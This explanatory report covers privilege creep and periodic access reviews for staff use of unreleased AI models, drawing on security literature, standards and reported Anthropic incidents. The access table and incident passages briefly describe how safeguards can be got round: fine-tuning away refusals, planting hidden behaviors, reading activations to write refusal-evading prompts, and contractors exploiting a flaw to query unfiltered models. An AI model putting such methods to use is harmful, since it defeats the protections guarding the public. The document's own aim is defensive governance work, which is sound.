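# Privilege creep and periodic access reviews for staff use of unreleased AI models

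## Staff access to unreleased models: what a grant is and who holds one

Privilege creep, a term from information security, is the build-up of access that a person or program no longer needs. In any large organization, people who change teams get new permissions, and often nobody removes the old ones. At AI companies, some of those permissions let staff use unreleased models. The usual remedy is a periodic access review, in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes each existing permission. Organizations can also set an end date when they grant a permission. AI companies publish little about how they do either, so most of the evidence comes from other large organizations.

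### Unreleased models and why companies use them

An unreleased model is one that only its developer, and sometimes a few outsiders, can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from "internally deployed" ones, which do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its infrastructure, and may also be sold to the public. A released model can also have unreleased versions. The best known is the helpful-only model, which follows instructions but hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

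Many models are unreleased only temporarily. Developers keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internal for months while staff test their safety, measure their abilities and refine them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A developer may also have reason to keep a model internal after testing, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot use it. Google's engineers have a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that AI Frontiers describes as internal-only. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) states in its definition of internal deployment that a developer's exclusive access can be temporary or permanent.

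The gap between internal and public models widened during 2026. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed its internal models and stated that none had capabilities beyond Claude Opus 4.6, then its best commercial model. Its August report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plan to release Model 2 and had not put it through its full set of pre-release tests (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely.

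Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and another over whether to train new models at all. Neither company disputed the gap in the replies Axios printed. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back.

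Release normally solves part of the access problem, because permission to chat with a model stops being sensitive on the day the model ships. A company that forgot to remove such permissions has then lost little. If the model never ships, every forgotten permission stays sensitive until somebody removes it. These permissions are also valuable. Mills's examples of what unreleased models can do include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented after using an unreleased research version of Claude.

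### Kinds of access

Permission to "use a model" can mean several things, depending partly on which protections are in place. A commercial model usually has two layers of protection, its training to refuse harmful requests and a separate set of filters around it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters, themselves language models, that scan the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. A company can switch the filters off and leave the refusal training in place. The table lists the kinds of access from least to most sensitive.

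| Access | What the holder can do | What a misuser, or a thief of the account, could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a release candidate | Use a nearly finished version, with refusal training and filters both working | Tell a competitor what the model can do before its launch |
| Filters off | Use a version that has only its refusal training | Get dangerous instructions with a trick prompt that the filters would have caught |
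| Helpful-only model | Use a version that does not refuse | Ask openly for help with a weapon or a cyberattack and get it |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Train the refusals away, or plant a hidden behavior in a version that colleagues go on to use |
| Reading activations | See the numbers the model computes internally while it handles a prompt | Work out what sets off a refusal and write prompts that avoid it |
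| Reading or copying weights | Open the files of learned numbers that make up the model | Run a private copy elsewhere, with no filters and no logs |

The order is approximate. Fine-tuning access provides most of what a helpful-only model offers, since a little further training can remove refusals. Tools for reading activations often run on machines that have the weights in memory, which can give an interpretability researcher nearly the access described in the last row, whatever the permission is called.

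Some internal permissions span several categories in the table. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal users can sometimes change a model's connections to other tools or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's question. An employee with that permission could redirect a system toward harmful ends on purpose, or by accident with a badly written prompt. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns of accidental risks from fine-tuning too, because staff who fine-tune models create variants that are hard to track, and other employees may use them without checking what is in them.

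Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a lapse in which, according to The Next Web, its biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later ran a model over every human turn from the period. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

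A second incident on the same platforms was closer to theft. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which a program uses in place of a password, and used it on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its filters for blocking biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Neither incident is privilege creep in the strict sense, because the problem was how people got the access, not that they kept it after they stopped needing it. But an account with leftover permissions would give a thief the same opportunities without anyone having to exploit a flaw in the platform.

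A company can cut off a misused chat account in minutes, but once somebody has copied a model's weights, revoking their access does not undo the damage. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and it makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It still says that its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request time-limited access to them. Anyone who keeps persistent access after the work that required it ends therefore remains, for no benefit, in a group that the company does not claim it can stop.

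### From a request to a working query

In an invented example, a researcher on a safety team wants to find out how much a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She needs the helpful-only model, because the ordinary version would refuse most of her questions and she would learn how well it refuses instead of what it knows. The parts of this example are the same as those of an ordinary corporate access system.

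She already has her team's role, a named bundle of permissions that everyone in the same job receives on joining. It might let her chat with release candidates, use the team's test code and draw on a share of its computing budget. A grant is one permission held by one person or program, so each permission in her bundle is a grant. Security writers also call this an "entitlement". Roles save work because a company with hundreds of staff and thousands of possible permissions could hardly decide on every pairing separately. Her team's role does not include the helpful-only model because most members never use it.

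So she files a request. On the form, she names the model she wants and explains why in two sentences about the test. The request goes to an approver, who might be her manager or the person responsible for the model. The approver, who knows about the test, reads the request and agrees.

After approval, she gets access when the access system adds her account to a group, which is a list of accounts. An engineer had earlier set a rule that any account on this list may send queries to the helpful-only model, so her new grant is her place on the list.

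That afternoon she sends her first question. Before passing it to the model, the server identifies her account from her login or API key, then checks whether that account is in a group with permission for that model. Both steps succeed and the model answers. The server repeats both steps for every later question. It never uses the two sentences she wrote in the request form to explain why she needed access, because access depends only on group membership.

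Security engineers would judge her grant by the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer set out in 1974. Under this principle, each person or program should hold only the access its current work needs. She should be able to query the helpful-only model, but her test gives her no reason to fine-tune it or copy its weights. The principle also limits how long she should hold the access, because her current work will end. Her approver decided what access she needed in a minute by reading the form, but nobody has yet had occasion to decide how long she should keep it.

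Groups make both limits harder to keep. If the engineer's rule covers "all helpful-only models" rather than one specific model, she will also be able to query next spring's model without making a new request, and perhaps without knowing she can.

She now has standing access, which works at any hour, whether or not she is running a test, until someone removes it. Standing access is convenient, and for a researcher who queries the model all day it may be the only practical arrangement. But it also remains active during the hours and months when she does not need it, when someone who stole her account could use it, or she could use it by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still being built, to keep employees from accidentally running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) with weaker safeguards than intended.

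### Broad deployment and development access

The number of people in the researcher's position depends on how widely a company has opened a given model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, includes a company survey that distinguishes two levels of access. In broad deployment, many teams have the model for normal use. In development access, only specific teams or projects have it, and they are "actively testing the model or developing it further." A single model can be at both levels at once. For example, a release candidate may be open to most of the company while its helpful-only version is open to one or two teams. The survey also lists time-bound access to helpful-only models as one safeguard a company might report.

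*AI Behind Closed Doors* divides the possible holders more finely, into the whole company, selected teams or projects, and a few individuals such as company leaders. Contractors may count as part of the whole company, depending on their contracts. Access can also go to outside testers and to programs, including other AI systems. The primer found no public information on whether companies widen internal access in stages, as they often do with a public release.

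Privilege creep affects the two levels differently. Under broad deployment, nearly everyone has the model because they work at the company, so the grant naturally ends when they leave, and changing teams doesn't affect it. Development access depends on a particular project. Because the survey's definition includes the word "actively", a holder can stop qualifying at any time. A careful company would also keep the more sensitive kinds of access, such as helpful-only models and fine-tuning, at this level.

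Suppose the researcher's test takes three weeks, and she then writes up the results and moves to another project. She knows she has finished, and her manager probably does too, but the access system has no record of it. Her account is still on the list, and the server still accepts her queries. Her request was reasonable and her approver was right to grant it, but access given for a good reason still needs a way to end.

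## Privilege creep: how staff keep access they no longer need

A grant becomes stale when its holder no longer needs it but can still use it. Privilege creep is the build-up of stale grants held by one person or program. The researcher who finished her three-week test and moved to another project has one stale grant. If the same thing happens on her next four projects, she will have five, even though each approval was sensible.

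The definition of privilege creep depends on what counts as need. A workable test is whether a staff member's current work includes something they could not do without the access. By this test, they can stop needing access as soon as their work changes, even if the permission and the model stay the same.

### Neighboring problems

Privilege creep is only one reason people have more access than they need, and security writers often put several of these reasons under one name. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (2008), describe a case of creep in which an employer set an employee's permissions correctly but did not adjust them when she changed departments. If the employer had instead given her permissions on her first day that her work never required, those would be never-needed access. A list of her permissions would look the same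 in both cases, but a more careful approver could have prevented only the never-needed access, because the access that became creep was right on the day of approval. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the permissions of AI agents, also counts the two separately.

Privilege escalation means gaining access that nobody granted, usually by exploiting a flaw or deceiving someone. The contractors who obtained an API key through a flaw in Anthropic's feedback platforms escalated their privileges. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas about human insiders to AI systems, mentions both that employees keep old rights when they change roles and that malicious insiders may deliberately engineer new ones. Privilege creep requires no bad intent and breaks no technical rule, so tools that detect break-ins will not detect it.

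Lanterman (2023) also counts access that people keep after leaving an organization as privilege creep. This looser usage obscures a practical difference, since a departure can be easier to detect than the end of a task. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), interviewed 13 administrators who controlled access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organizations. One of them, at a private university, had linked the swipe-card system to the registrar's records, so that people who left the university lost their access automatically. He could do this because another department already recorded every departure, but no department records when a researcher finishes a test.

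Accounts left open after employees leave are still dangerous. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59 percent of the attackers were former employees and 43 percent still had authorized access. But closing those accounts promptly does not change the permissions of people who stay.

### How access accumulates

Most of what researchers know about the causes comes from those interviews and from a field study of banks. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, reports on repeated visits to retail and investment banks and on three weeks that team members spent inside one investment bank's security group. Neither study covers an AI company, and both are nearly twenty years old. They are better evidence of how creep happens than of how common it would be at an AI developer today.

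The most basic cause of privilege creep is that nobody asks for access to be removed. A researcher who lacks a permission finds out as soon as her query fails, and she asks for it, but she doesn't notice a permission she no longer needs. Her manager may know that she has finished, but usually cannot see or edit the access list, and the administrator who can edit it does not know what she is working on. Bauer and colleagues found this split throughout their interviews. Six of the 13 administrators recalled not being told about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) also attributes creep to access being easier to grant than to revoke. It is a vendor's white paper promoting an alternative to standing access and offers no field data, but the interviews support its argument.

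*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, requires an organization to notify its account managers when an account is no longer necessary, when a user leaves or transfers, and when an individual's use of a system or "need-to-know" changes. Only the last of these covers a researcher who finishes a test and stays on the same team. A personnel department can report transfers, but the researcher or her manager has to report that a test is over, and by then they are busy with other work. NIST lets each organization choose the deadline for these notices and does not specify who must send them.

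When staff move, organizations often provide access for the new job without revoking access for the old one, according to *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), which draws on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents. In theory, a move should be the easiest time to remove old access. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) describes an administrator who simply deletes a person's old roles and assigns new ones when their job changes.

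The two managers involved in a transfer also have different incentives. Under TAMU-CC's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, the transfer rule at a Texas university, the new manager requests the new rights and the former manager ends the old ones. The new manager has a reason to act quickly, because the employee cannot start work until the request goes through. The former manager gains nothing by acting quickly, and has a reason to wait if the employee may still have to answer questions or fix something during the handover. Because a handover rarely has an official last day, the old access remains when the questions stop after a few weeks.

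Frequent reorganization makes privilege creep worse. While one investment bank was reviewing its permissions, a group of 3,000 people had 1,000 structural changes in a few months, and 158 people in another group changed positions within weeks. Many of the bank's employees also reported to several managers for different projects, so it was often unclear who should end someone's access. IT staff joked to Sinclair and colleagues that they could trace a person's career from the permissions they had collected.

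A short loan to another team can leave even less of a record than a transfer. If a researcher helps with a product launch for a month, her job title, manager and cost center stay the same, so a system that monitors personnel records won't detect the move. During an interview with Bauer and colleagues, one administrator took a call about an employee who was filling in for someone in another department. He worked out from memory whether she needed a temporary exception and told his assistant to fix the problem, without touching a computer. He said that exceptions are hard to manage, that it is hard to remember they exist, and that his own memory was the most complete documentation his organization had. Four of the administrators tried to ban exceptions, but a ban would be impractical for a company that regularly lends researchers to launches.

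Putting one group inside another saves work, but it can also preserve access that someone has tried to remove. In the hospital example in *Role-Based Access Controls*, the role of doctor contains the role of intern, so every doctor automatically gets whatever interns can use. An AI company might similarly place its whole safety-evaluation group inside the group that may query a helpful-only model. Suppose an evaluator is on the model's list twice, under her own name because of an old request and through her team. When she changes teams, a manager deletes her name from the list. But if she stays in the safety-evaluation group, perhaps because it also controls some shared documents, the server still accepts her queries. To discover this, someone has to trace every group she belongs to and every group that contains one of those. Some access systems do not help much with this. One administrator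 in the interviews could look up whether a particular person could enter a particular room, but his system could not list everyone who could.

Copying one employee's permissions to another spreads stale access. The large investment banks had thousands of information systems and millions of possible permissions, and few managers knew which ones a new employee would need. Sinclair and colleagues found that a common solution was to copy the permissions of the "most well-endowed person in the department". This ensures that the newcomer can work on the first day, but it also gives them everything the colleague has accumulated, including permissions from jobs the newcomer never did. Under the strict definition, the newcomer's extra access is not creep, because they never needed it. But it results from the colleague's creep, and it remains even if someone later removes the colleague's stale permissions.

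Roles can also widen over time. When one member of a team needs an extra permission, the quickest fix may be to add it to the team's role, which gives it to everyone. Removing it later is harder, because someone must first check that no member still uses it. *Role-Based Access Controls* assumes that the contents of a role stay fairly constant or change slowly, which is a poor assumption for a research team that adopts new tools every month. The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. Sinclair and colleagues raised gradual "drift" in roles only as a possibility, because the bank they knew best was just starting to deploy roles. They did see that maintaining roles could become a large task. At one retail bank, a team had spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications.

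In *Entitlement creep*, Bedard (2021) puts much of the blame on manual processing, in which people forget to remove old access. Bedard was a marketing director at ForgeRock, which sells software to automate this work. Forgetting is part of the cause, but automation would help more with transfers, which leave a record, than with loans and finished projects, which often don't leave one.

The amount of access that accumulates is harder to establish. Banks gave Sinclair and colleagues examples in which 50 to 90 percent of the people with access to some data store also had old access that they no longer needed. The researchers did not measure these figures themselves, and people tend to offer their worst cases as examples. The figures also count anyone with at least one leftover permission, so they could be high even if most individual permissions were still in use. A firmer number comes from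 one investment bank's review, which cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50 percent. The permissions removed included some that employees had never needed, as well as some that they turned out to need after all. Vendor surveys are weaker evidence still. In a 2008 survey by the research firm Ponemon for the software company Aveksa, 78 percent of 700 American IT practitioners believed that employees got access to data they did not need, according to *IT firms report widespread data risks*. The survey measured opinion, and the question concerned access that was excessive when granted.

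### Eighteen months of one researcher's access

Stale access grants can add up quickly. In an invented example, a researcher spends six months on a safety-testing team, then six on a team that trains models, which lends him to a launch for one month. In month 12 he joins an interpretability team. He receives each grant on the day he first needs it, and nobody removes any.

| Grant | What it lets him do | Months in which he needs it | Grant-months held by month 18 | Grant-months unneeded |
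|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Query models with the filters off | 0 to 6 | 18 | 12 |
| B | Read the safety team's hazardous test questions | 0 to 6 | 18 | 12 |
| C | Fine-tune models | 6 to 12 | 12 | 6 |
| D | Publish a model version for colleagues to use | 6 to 12 | 12 | 6 |
| E | Edit the system prompt of a model about to launch | 9 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| F | Read a model's activations | 12 on | 6 | 0 |
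| Total | | | 75 | 44 |

At month 18 he holds six grants and needs one, so five are stale. Over the whole period he has held 75 grant-months (one grant held for one month) and needed 31. The other 44, or 59 percent, were unneeded, even though he needed every grant when he received it.

A grant's unneeded time runs from the date the need ended to the date the grant is removed. Nobody has removed any of his grants, so the count here runs to month 18. It doesn't depend on how long he used each grant, so the one-month loan produced eight unneeded months, more than the fine-tuning permission he used for half a year. The total also grows faster over time. He accumulated no unneeded grant-months in the first six months, 14 in the second six and 30 in the last six.

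Removing his access at each team move would have prevented most of this. If his former managers had ended A and B at month 6 and C and D at month 12, the only unneeded access would have been eight months of E, from the loan. If the manager he left in month 12 had also known about the loan and ended E, the total would have been two months.

### Why combinations matter

Counting grants one at a time understates the risk, because some are much more dangerous together. Grant A removes only the filters, and grant C lets the employee undo only the refusal training. With both, he can query a model that has neither, if grant A covers models he has fine-tuned. This gives him roughly the same access as a helpful-only model would, which no approver agreed to. Grant D would let him share the altered model with colleagues.

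Six grants make 15 possible pairs. His work required only four of them at the same time: A with B, C with D, C with E, and D with E. The other 11, including A with C, exist only because nobody removed the older grants. An approver who sees one request at a time is unlikely to notice them. The person who approved grant C, for example, was deciding whether a member of a training team should be able to fine-tune models, and the answer was obviously yes.

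Banks use the term "toxic combination" for two access rights that are dangerous when one person holds both. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, an accounts-payable clerk is promoted but keeps the ability to write checks so that he can help at busy times. If his new job lets him edit and delete the records of those checks, he can steal money and hide the theft. Organizations normally prevent this through separation of duties, which Gardner and colleagues define as dividing a function among several people so that nobody can commit fraud or sabotage alone. Privilege creep can unintentionally undo that division when someone moves from one of those roles to another and keeps the old access.

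Bauer and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, relying on a published account rather than their own investigation. An employee of the French bank Société Générale moved from monitoring trades to making them, kept the access from his old job and later caused a $7.2 billion loss, which the bank reported in 2008. Bauer and colleagues attribute the loss only partly to leftover access, because he also knew from his old job how the bank monitored its traders. Revoking his permissions would not have removed that knowledge.

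An attacker who takes over an account also gains whatever its combined permissions allow. Bistolfi and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft that began with an old test account outside the company's working systems. The account had access to an application with greater permissions, which the attacker used to create more applications that could open corporate mailboxes. They call the case a textbook example of privilege creep, but their description doesn't establish that, since the test account may have had too much access from the day it was created. The attack does show how a neglected account can give an attacker a route to important systems.

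### Hard cases about need

Some access grants come to cover different models without any change to their wording. Suppose a company gives a researcher access to "the newest internal model". Each time the company finishes a stronger checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training), her grant switches to that one. Anthropic's strongest internal model in August 2026 was not the one it had in February. No public document suggests that Anthropic words its grants this way, but such a grant would have come to cover a very different system in those six months, without a new request or approval.

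Whether this is creep depends on her work. If her job is to test each new checkpoint, it is not creep, because she needs every model the grant covers. The company may still want to approve her again, because her approver accepted a smaller risk than the grant now carries. If she needed only the model that was newest on the day she asked, her access to its successors is never-needed access, and the fault is in how the company worded the grant. It becomes creep once her work no longer requires the newest model. After that, each new checkpoint makes her stale grant more dangerous, but it would still add only one to a count like the one in the table.

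The case of a former team member whom colleagues still consult every week is easier to judge if each grant is considered separately. Gardner and colleagues recommend disabling a person's old access after a move unless the person remains responsible for tasks from the previous job. If her former colleagues ask her to rerun a test on a helpful-only model, she still needs to query that model, so that grant is not creep. Her old fine-tuning permission is creep if the weekly questions never involve fine-tuning. If she answers everything from memory, she needs none of her old access. A company should sometimes remove a grant or move it to somebody else even when the person who has it needs it. The promoted clerk had a real use for his old access, but it was unsafe in combination with his new access.

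The hardest case is a safety researcher whose need is unpredictable. Suppose she investigates reports that a model has behaved dangerously, and twice a year, without warning, she needs a helpful-only version within the hour. Her grant is not creep, because responding quickly is part of her current job and she could not do it without access she can use at short notice. This holds even though, on a strict reading of least privilege, she does not need the access on the other 363 days, and her activity log would look just like that of someone who had forgotten the grant existed. NIST similarly distinguishes temporary accounts, which should end automatically, from rarely used accounts kept for special tasks, which stay available. Her grant would become creep as soon as the company gave the investigations to someone else.

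The drawback of this reasoning is that almost any researcher can say she might need something one day. Some organizations have accepted that argument for everyone. Sinclair and Smith report that several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's records, since working out who needs what was too complex and a wrong refusal could lead to a death. Few requests for an unreleased model are that urgent, and most researchers could wait a few hours for approval. To distinguish readiness from convenience, a company can ask whether it has assigned the person a duty to respond, and whether she needs access all the time or only needs to be able to get it quickly. For the second case, Sinclair and Smith describe systems in which an employee holds few rights by default and adds one back when a task requires it, sometimes with a manager's approval and sometimes with only a warning that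 someone will check afterwards.

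## Access recertification: what a periodic review asks and what it records

An access review, or recertification, is a periodic check in which a named person goes through existing grants and confirms or removes each one. Organizations run these reviews because holders almost never ask to give up access, and because outside rules often call for them. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, call the process "compliance-driven". The main purpose of a review is to remove access that people do not need, but it can also show that nobody is responsible for a grant or that someone lacks a permission their work requires.

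### One review cycle

Suppose an AI company reviews access to its helpful-only models every six months. The security team first decides which models, kinds of access and holders the review will cover. In a large organization, a full review can involve hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of grants, according to Baumer and colleagues, so the team may want to narrow it. But if the review covers only employees' own accounts, even careful reviewers will never see the grants held by contractors or by service accounts, which programs such as evaluation pipelines use.

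An engineer then exports the grants to a list, with one row for each holder and permission. If the export includes only names entered directly on a model's access list, it leaves out everyone who has access through another group. Rows can also be hard to understand. A manager who sees only "ho-eval-2, write" is unlikely to know that this permission lets the holder fine-tune a helpful-only model.

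Next, the security team sends each reviewer a share of the rows. After a reorganization, some rows go to managers who have left or who took over the team last week and don't know what its members were doing in the spring.

The reviewers then confirm or remove each grant. They may get some wrong, or confirm everything without judging any of it, which security writers call rubber-stamping. Some reviewers never answer, so the company has to decide in advance whether to keep or remove the grants they ignore. Keeping them lets a busy manager preserve access by doing nothing, but removing them may take away access that researchers need when their manager is on holiday.

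A reviewer's decision to remove a grant takes effect automatically only if the review software can edit the access list. In many systems, the decision instead creates a task for an administrator, who may put it off or remove the person from the wrong group. The company's records then show that the access has ended, while the server still accepts the holder's queries. The holder, who has stopped using the model, is unlikely to notice. It is unclear how often this happens. Baumer and colleagues list difficulties such as the number of grants and reviewers' lack of knowledge, but these all concern the review itself, not the removals that should follow.

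The company needs to check that removals took effect. An engineer can export the access list again and compare it with the review decisions, but the second export will miss any access the first one missed. It is safer to check directly whether the server would accept a query from each account that should have lost access.

Finally, the security team files the record. A useful record includes the original list, each reviewer's name, the date and outcome of every decision, and evidence of each removal. If the team keeps only a certificate of completion, nobody can later find out who confirmed a particular grant or what that reviewer saw. Some reviews never reach this stage. Baumer and colleagues note that an organization may still be working on one review when the next is due.

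### Who should decide

*To authorize or not authorize* (2014), an interview study of access reviews, found that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. At an AI company, no one person is likely to know all of this. Possible reviewers also have different reasons to keep or remove a grant.

| Reviewer | What they know | What they often don't know | What they stand to lose |
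|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | What the holder is working on | What a permission allows, and what the holder does for other teams | Their own team's time, if they remove access that someone needs |
| Model owner | What the model can do and how dangerous misuse would be | Whether a holder on another team has finished | Their standing, if someone misuses the model |
| Security team | How permissions combine, and when the holder last used them | Whether an unused permission still has a purpose | Blame for a breach, or for locking out a researcher before a deadline |
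| Holder | Whether the work is over | What a thief could do with all their access together | The access itself |

The reviewer is usually the researcher's manager, who has a reason to leave too much access in place. She hears within hours if she removes a grant the researcher needs, but probably nothing happens if she keeps an unnecessary one, and any eventual harm falls mostly on the company. A model owner has more reason to remove access, since the interruption affects another team. But an owner who doesn't know the people with access has to ask them or their managers, and may end up repeating what they say.

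The choice of reviewer also determines which grants are seen together. A manager normally sees all of one person's grants, so she could notice that a researcher who can query models with the filters off can also fine-tune them. The owner of a single model would see only one of those grants. NIST warns that separation-of-duties violations can span several systems, and tells organizations to consider all the systems together.

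Staff who hold access are poor sole reviewers of it because they gain little by giving it up, but they know best whether a task is finished. A company could ask them to name the current task that requires the access, then have their manager confirm the task and the model owner decide whether it justifies the risk. Reviewing each grant this way takes three people's time, so it makes more sense for fine-tuning or helpful-only access than for chatting with a release candidate.

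### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

A periodic review can remove a stale grant only on its next scheduled date. If people stop needing access at random times and reviewers make no mistakes, a grant stays stale for half the review interval on average. With reviews every six months, that is three months, more than four times the length of a three-week safety test.

With no reviews, the researcher who collected six grants in 18 months had 44 unneeded grant-months. Perfect reviews every six months would have reduced this to 15 on average, but depending on the dates, the total could range from 2, if every review fell on the day he changed teams, to almost 26, if every review fell just before he moved. Quarterly reviews would bring the average down to 7.5 but double the reviewers' work.

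Some organizations review access quarterly when the rules require only a yearly review. Baumer and colleagues report that these organizations hope to avoid failing an audit for low reviewer participation. They may not be trying to remove access sooner.

A company can instead start a review when something changes, most often when an employee transfers. When someone moves to another position, NIST requires the organization to confirm that they still need their current access and to modify it if they don't. This applies to moves that are permanent or long enough to warrant a review, so a researcher's one-month loan to a product launch might not count.

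A new model is another natural trigger for a review, especially if existing grants will cover it automatically. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that major AI models came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a six-month interval between reviews would include at least one release. For each new model, the company could review everyone whose grant covers "the newest internal model". Or it could start the model with an empty access list, so that people have to request access again and there are no existing grants to review.

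A rise in a model's assessed risk can also call for a review, even if the work of the people with access hasn't changed. Suppose new tests show that a model is much better at planning cyberattacks than the company had thought. Ten researchers may all truthfully say they still need it, so the reviewer also has to ask whether their need still justifies the risk. Perhaps two of them could run the experiments for everyone. A line manager may not know about the new test results, so the model owner or security team would have to start this review.

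The end of a test often leaves no record, so a company that relied on triggers alone would miss much of its stale access. Calendar reviews catch some of these cases later. A sensible arrangement uses triggers for changes the company can detect and calendar reviews for the rest.

### What the general standards require

Much of the pressure to review access comes from financial regulation. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Leftover access can undermine those controls, as in the example of the promoted clerk. Baumer and colleagues list the act among the rules behind periodic access reviews, along with banking rules and the US health-privacy law HIPAA. The text of Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention access reviews, but a completed review is one piece of evidence for the yearly assessment.

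Two controls in the NIST catalogue, which US federal agencies use, cover access reviews. AC-2 requires an organization to review accounts for compliance with its own account-management rules. A reviewer could satisfy it by checking that every account was properly approved, even if the holder finished the work a year ago. AC-6(7) requires the organization to review people's privileges "to validate the need" for them, and to remove or reassign privileges where necessary. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether each person still needs their access. If the reviewer cannot establish that need, the organization should take corrective action, which suggests that access should not simply continue when a reviewer leaves an entry unanswered.

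Both controls let the organization choose the interval. FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, sets one for AC-6(7). Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)* gives it as at least once a year, but this is a vendor's copy and may differ from the official text.

ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is looser. The 2022 edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) requires organizations to grant, review, modify and remove access rights according to their own policy. It doesn't specify how often to review access, who should do it or what question the reviewer must answer. Organizations must keep enough documentation to be confident that they carried out their processes as planned, so the records mainly need to show that the review followed the policy. Organizations can exclude a control if they justify doing so. An outsider therefore can't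 tell from a certificate how often a company reviews access to its models, or whether anyone considers whether staff need that access.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has the most specific requirements. It applies to organizations that handle payment cards, which must review all user accounts and privileges, including those of outside vendors, at least once every six months. They must confirm that each person's access is still appropriate for their job and deal with any that isn't. Management must then acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. These requirements became mandatory on March 31, 2025. Each organization uses a risk analysis to decide how often to review accounts used by programs.

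The payment card standard requires a decision about access and evidence of that decision. An outside assessor tests the review by reading policies, interviewing staff and examining the documented results. This can show that management signed a statement that access is appropriate, but the assessor doesn't have to establish independently that each holder needs their access.

### What a signed review can prove

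A signed review might support the claim that someone looked at the grants, that someone judged them, or that the holders need them. The signature alone is reasonable evidence only that someone looked, and even that is doubtful if the software lets a reviewer confirm every grant with one button. Even a careful reviewer can be wrong, perhaps because she thinks a test is still running when it finished last week. If someone signed the review without judging the grants, many of them may still be necessary, but the review gives no reason to believe so.

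Internal auditors could test the stronger claims. They work for a company or under contract to it, but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers create an internal audit function whose scope includes access controls for unreleased models. They don't set out a test for access reviews, but their distinction between design and operating effectiveness suggests how one would work. A control has design effectiveness if it would manage the risk when people follow it, and operating effectiveness if it does so in practice.

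An auditor can test the design of a review by reading the procedure for gaps. For example, the list may omit access through nested groups, the reviewer may not know enough to decide, or no one may be assigned to check that access was removed. This test requires only internal documents, and it can show that a review would fail even if everyone followed the procedure.

To tell whether reviewers considered each grant, the auditor needs evidence of how they behaved. The software's timestamps might show that a manager confirmed 200 grants in three minutes, which is less than a second for each. Slower decisions are weaker evidence of care, since the manager may have left the page open while doing something else. The auditor can also pick a few confirmed grants and ask the manager what each one allows and why the holder needs it. Managers may invent a reason afterwards, so it helps to also check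 grants where the right decision is already clear. For example, if a project ended a month before the review, the auditor can check whether reviewers removed the grants that served only that project.

The auditor has a harder time establishing whether a holder needs access, because she has to judge this without relying on the reviewer's judgment. She could draw a random sample of confirmed grants and compare each with the holder's assigned work on the day of the review. She could then ask the project lead whether the holder could have done that work without the access. Server logs would help her choose which cases to examine closely, but frequency of use doesn't establish need. An on-call researcher may need a grant despite rarely using it, and another researcher may use a helpful-only model every day for work that the ordinary version could do.

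If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen grants and finds that holders needed all of them, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all confirmed grants were unnecessary. If 12 of the 60 were unnecessary, the true share is probably between 12 and 32 percent. These figures apply only to the grants on the list, so she would also need to search for access that the export missed.

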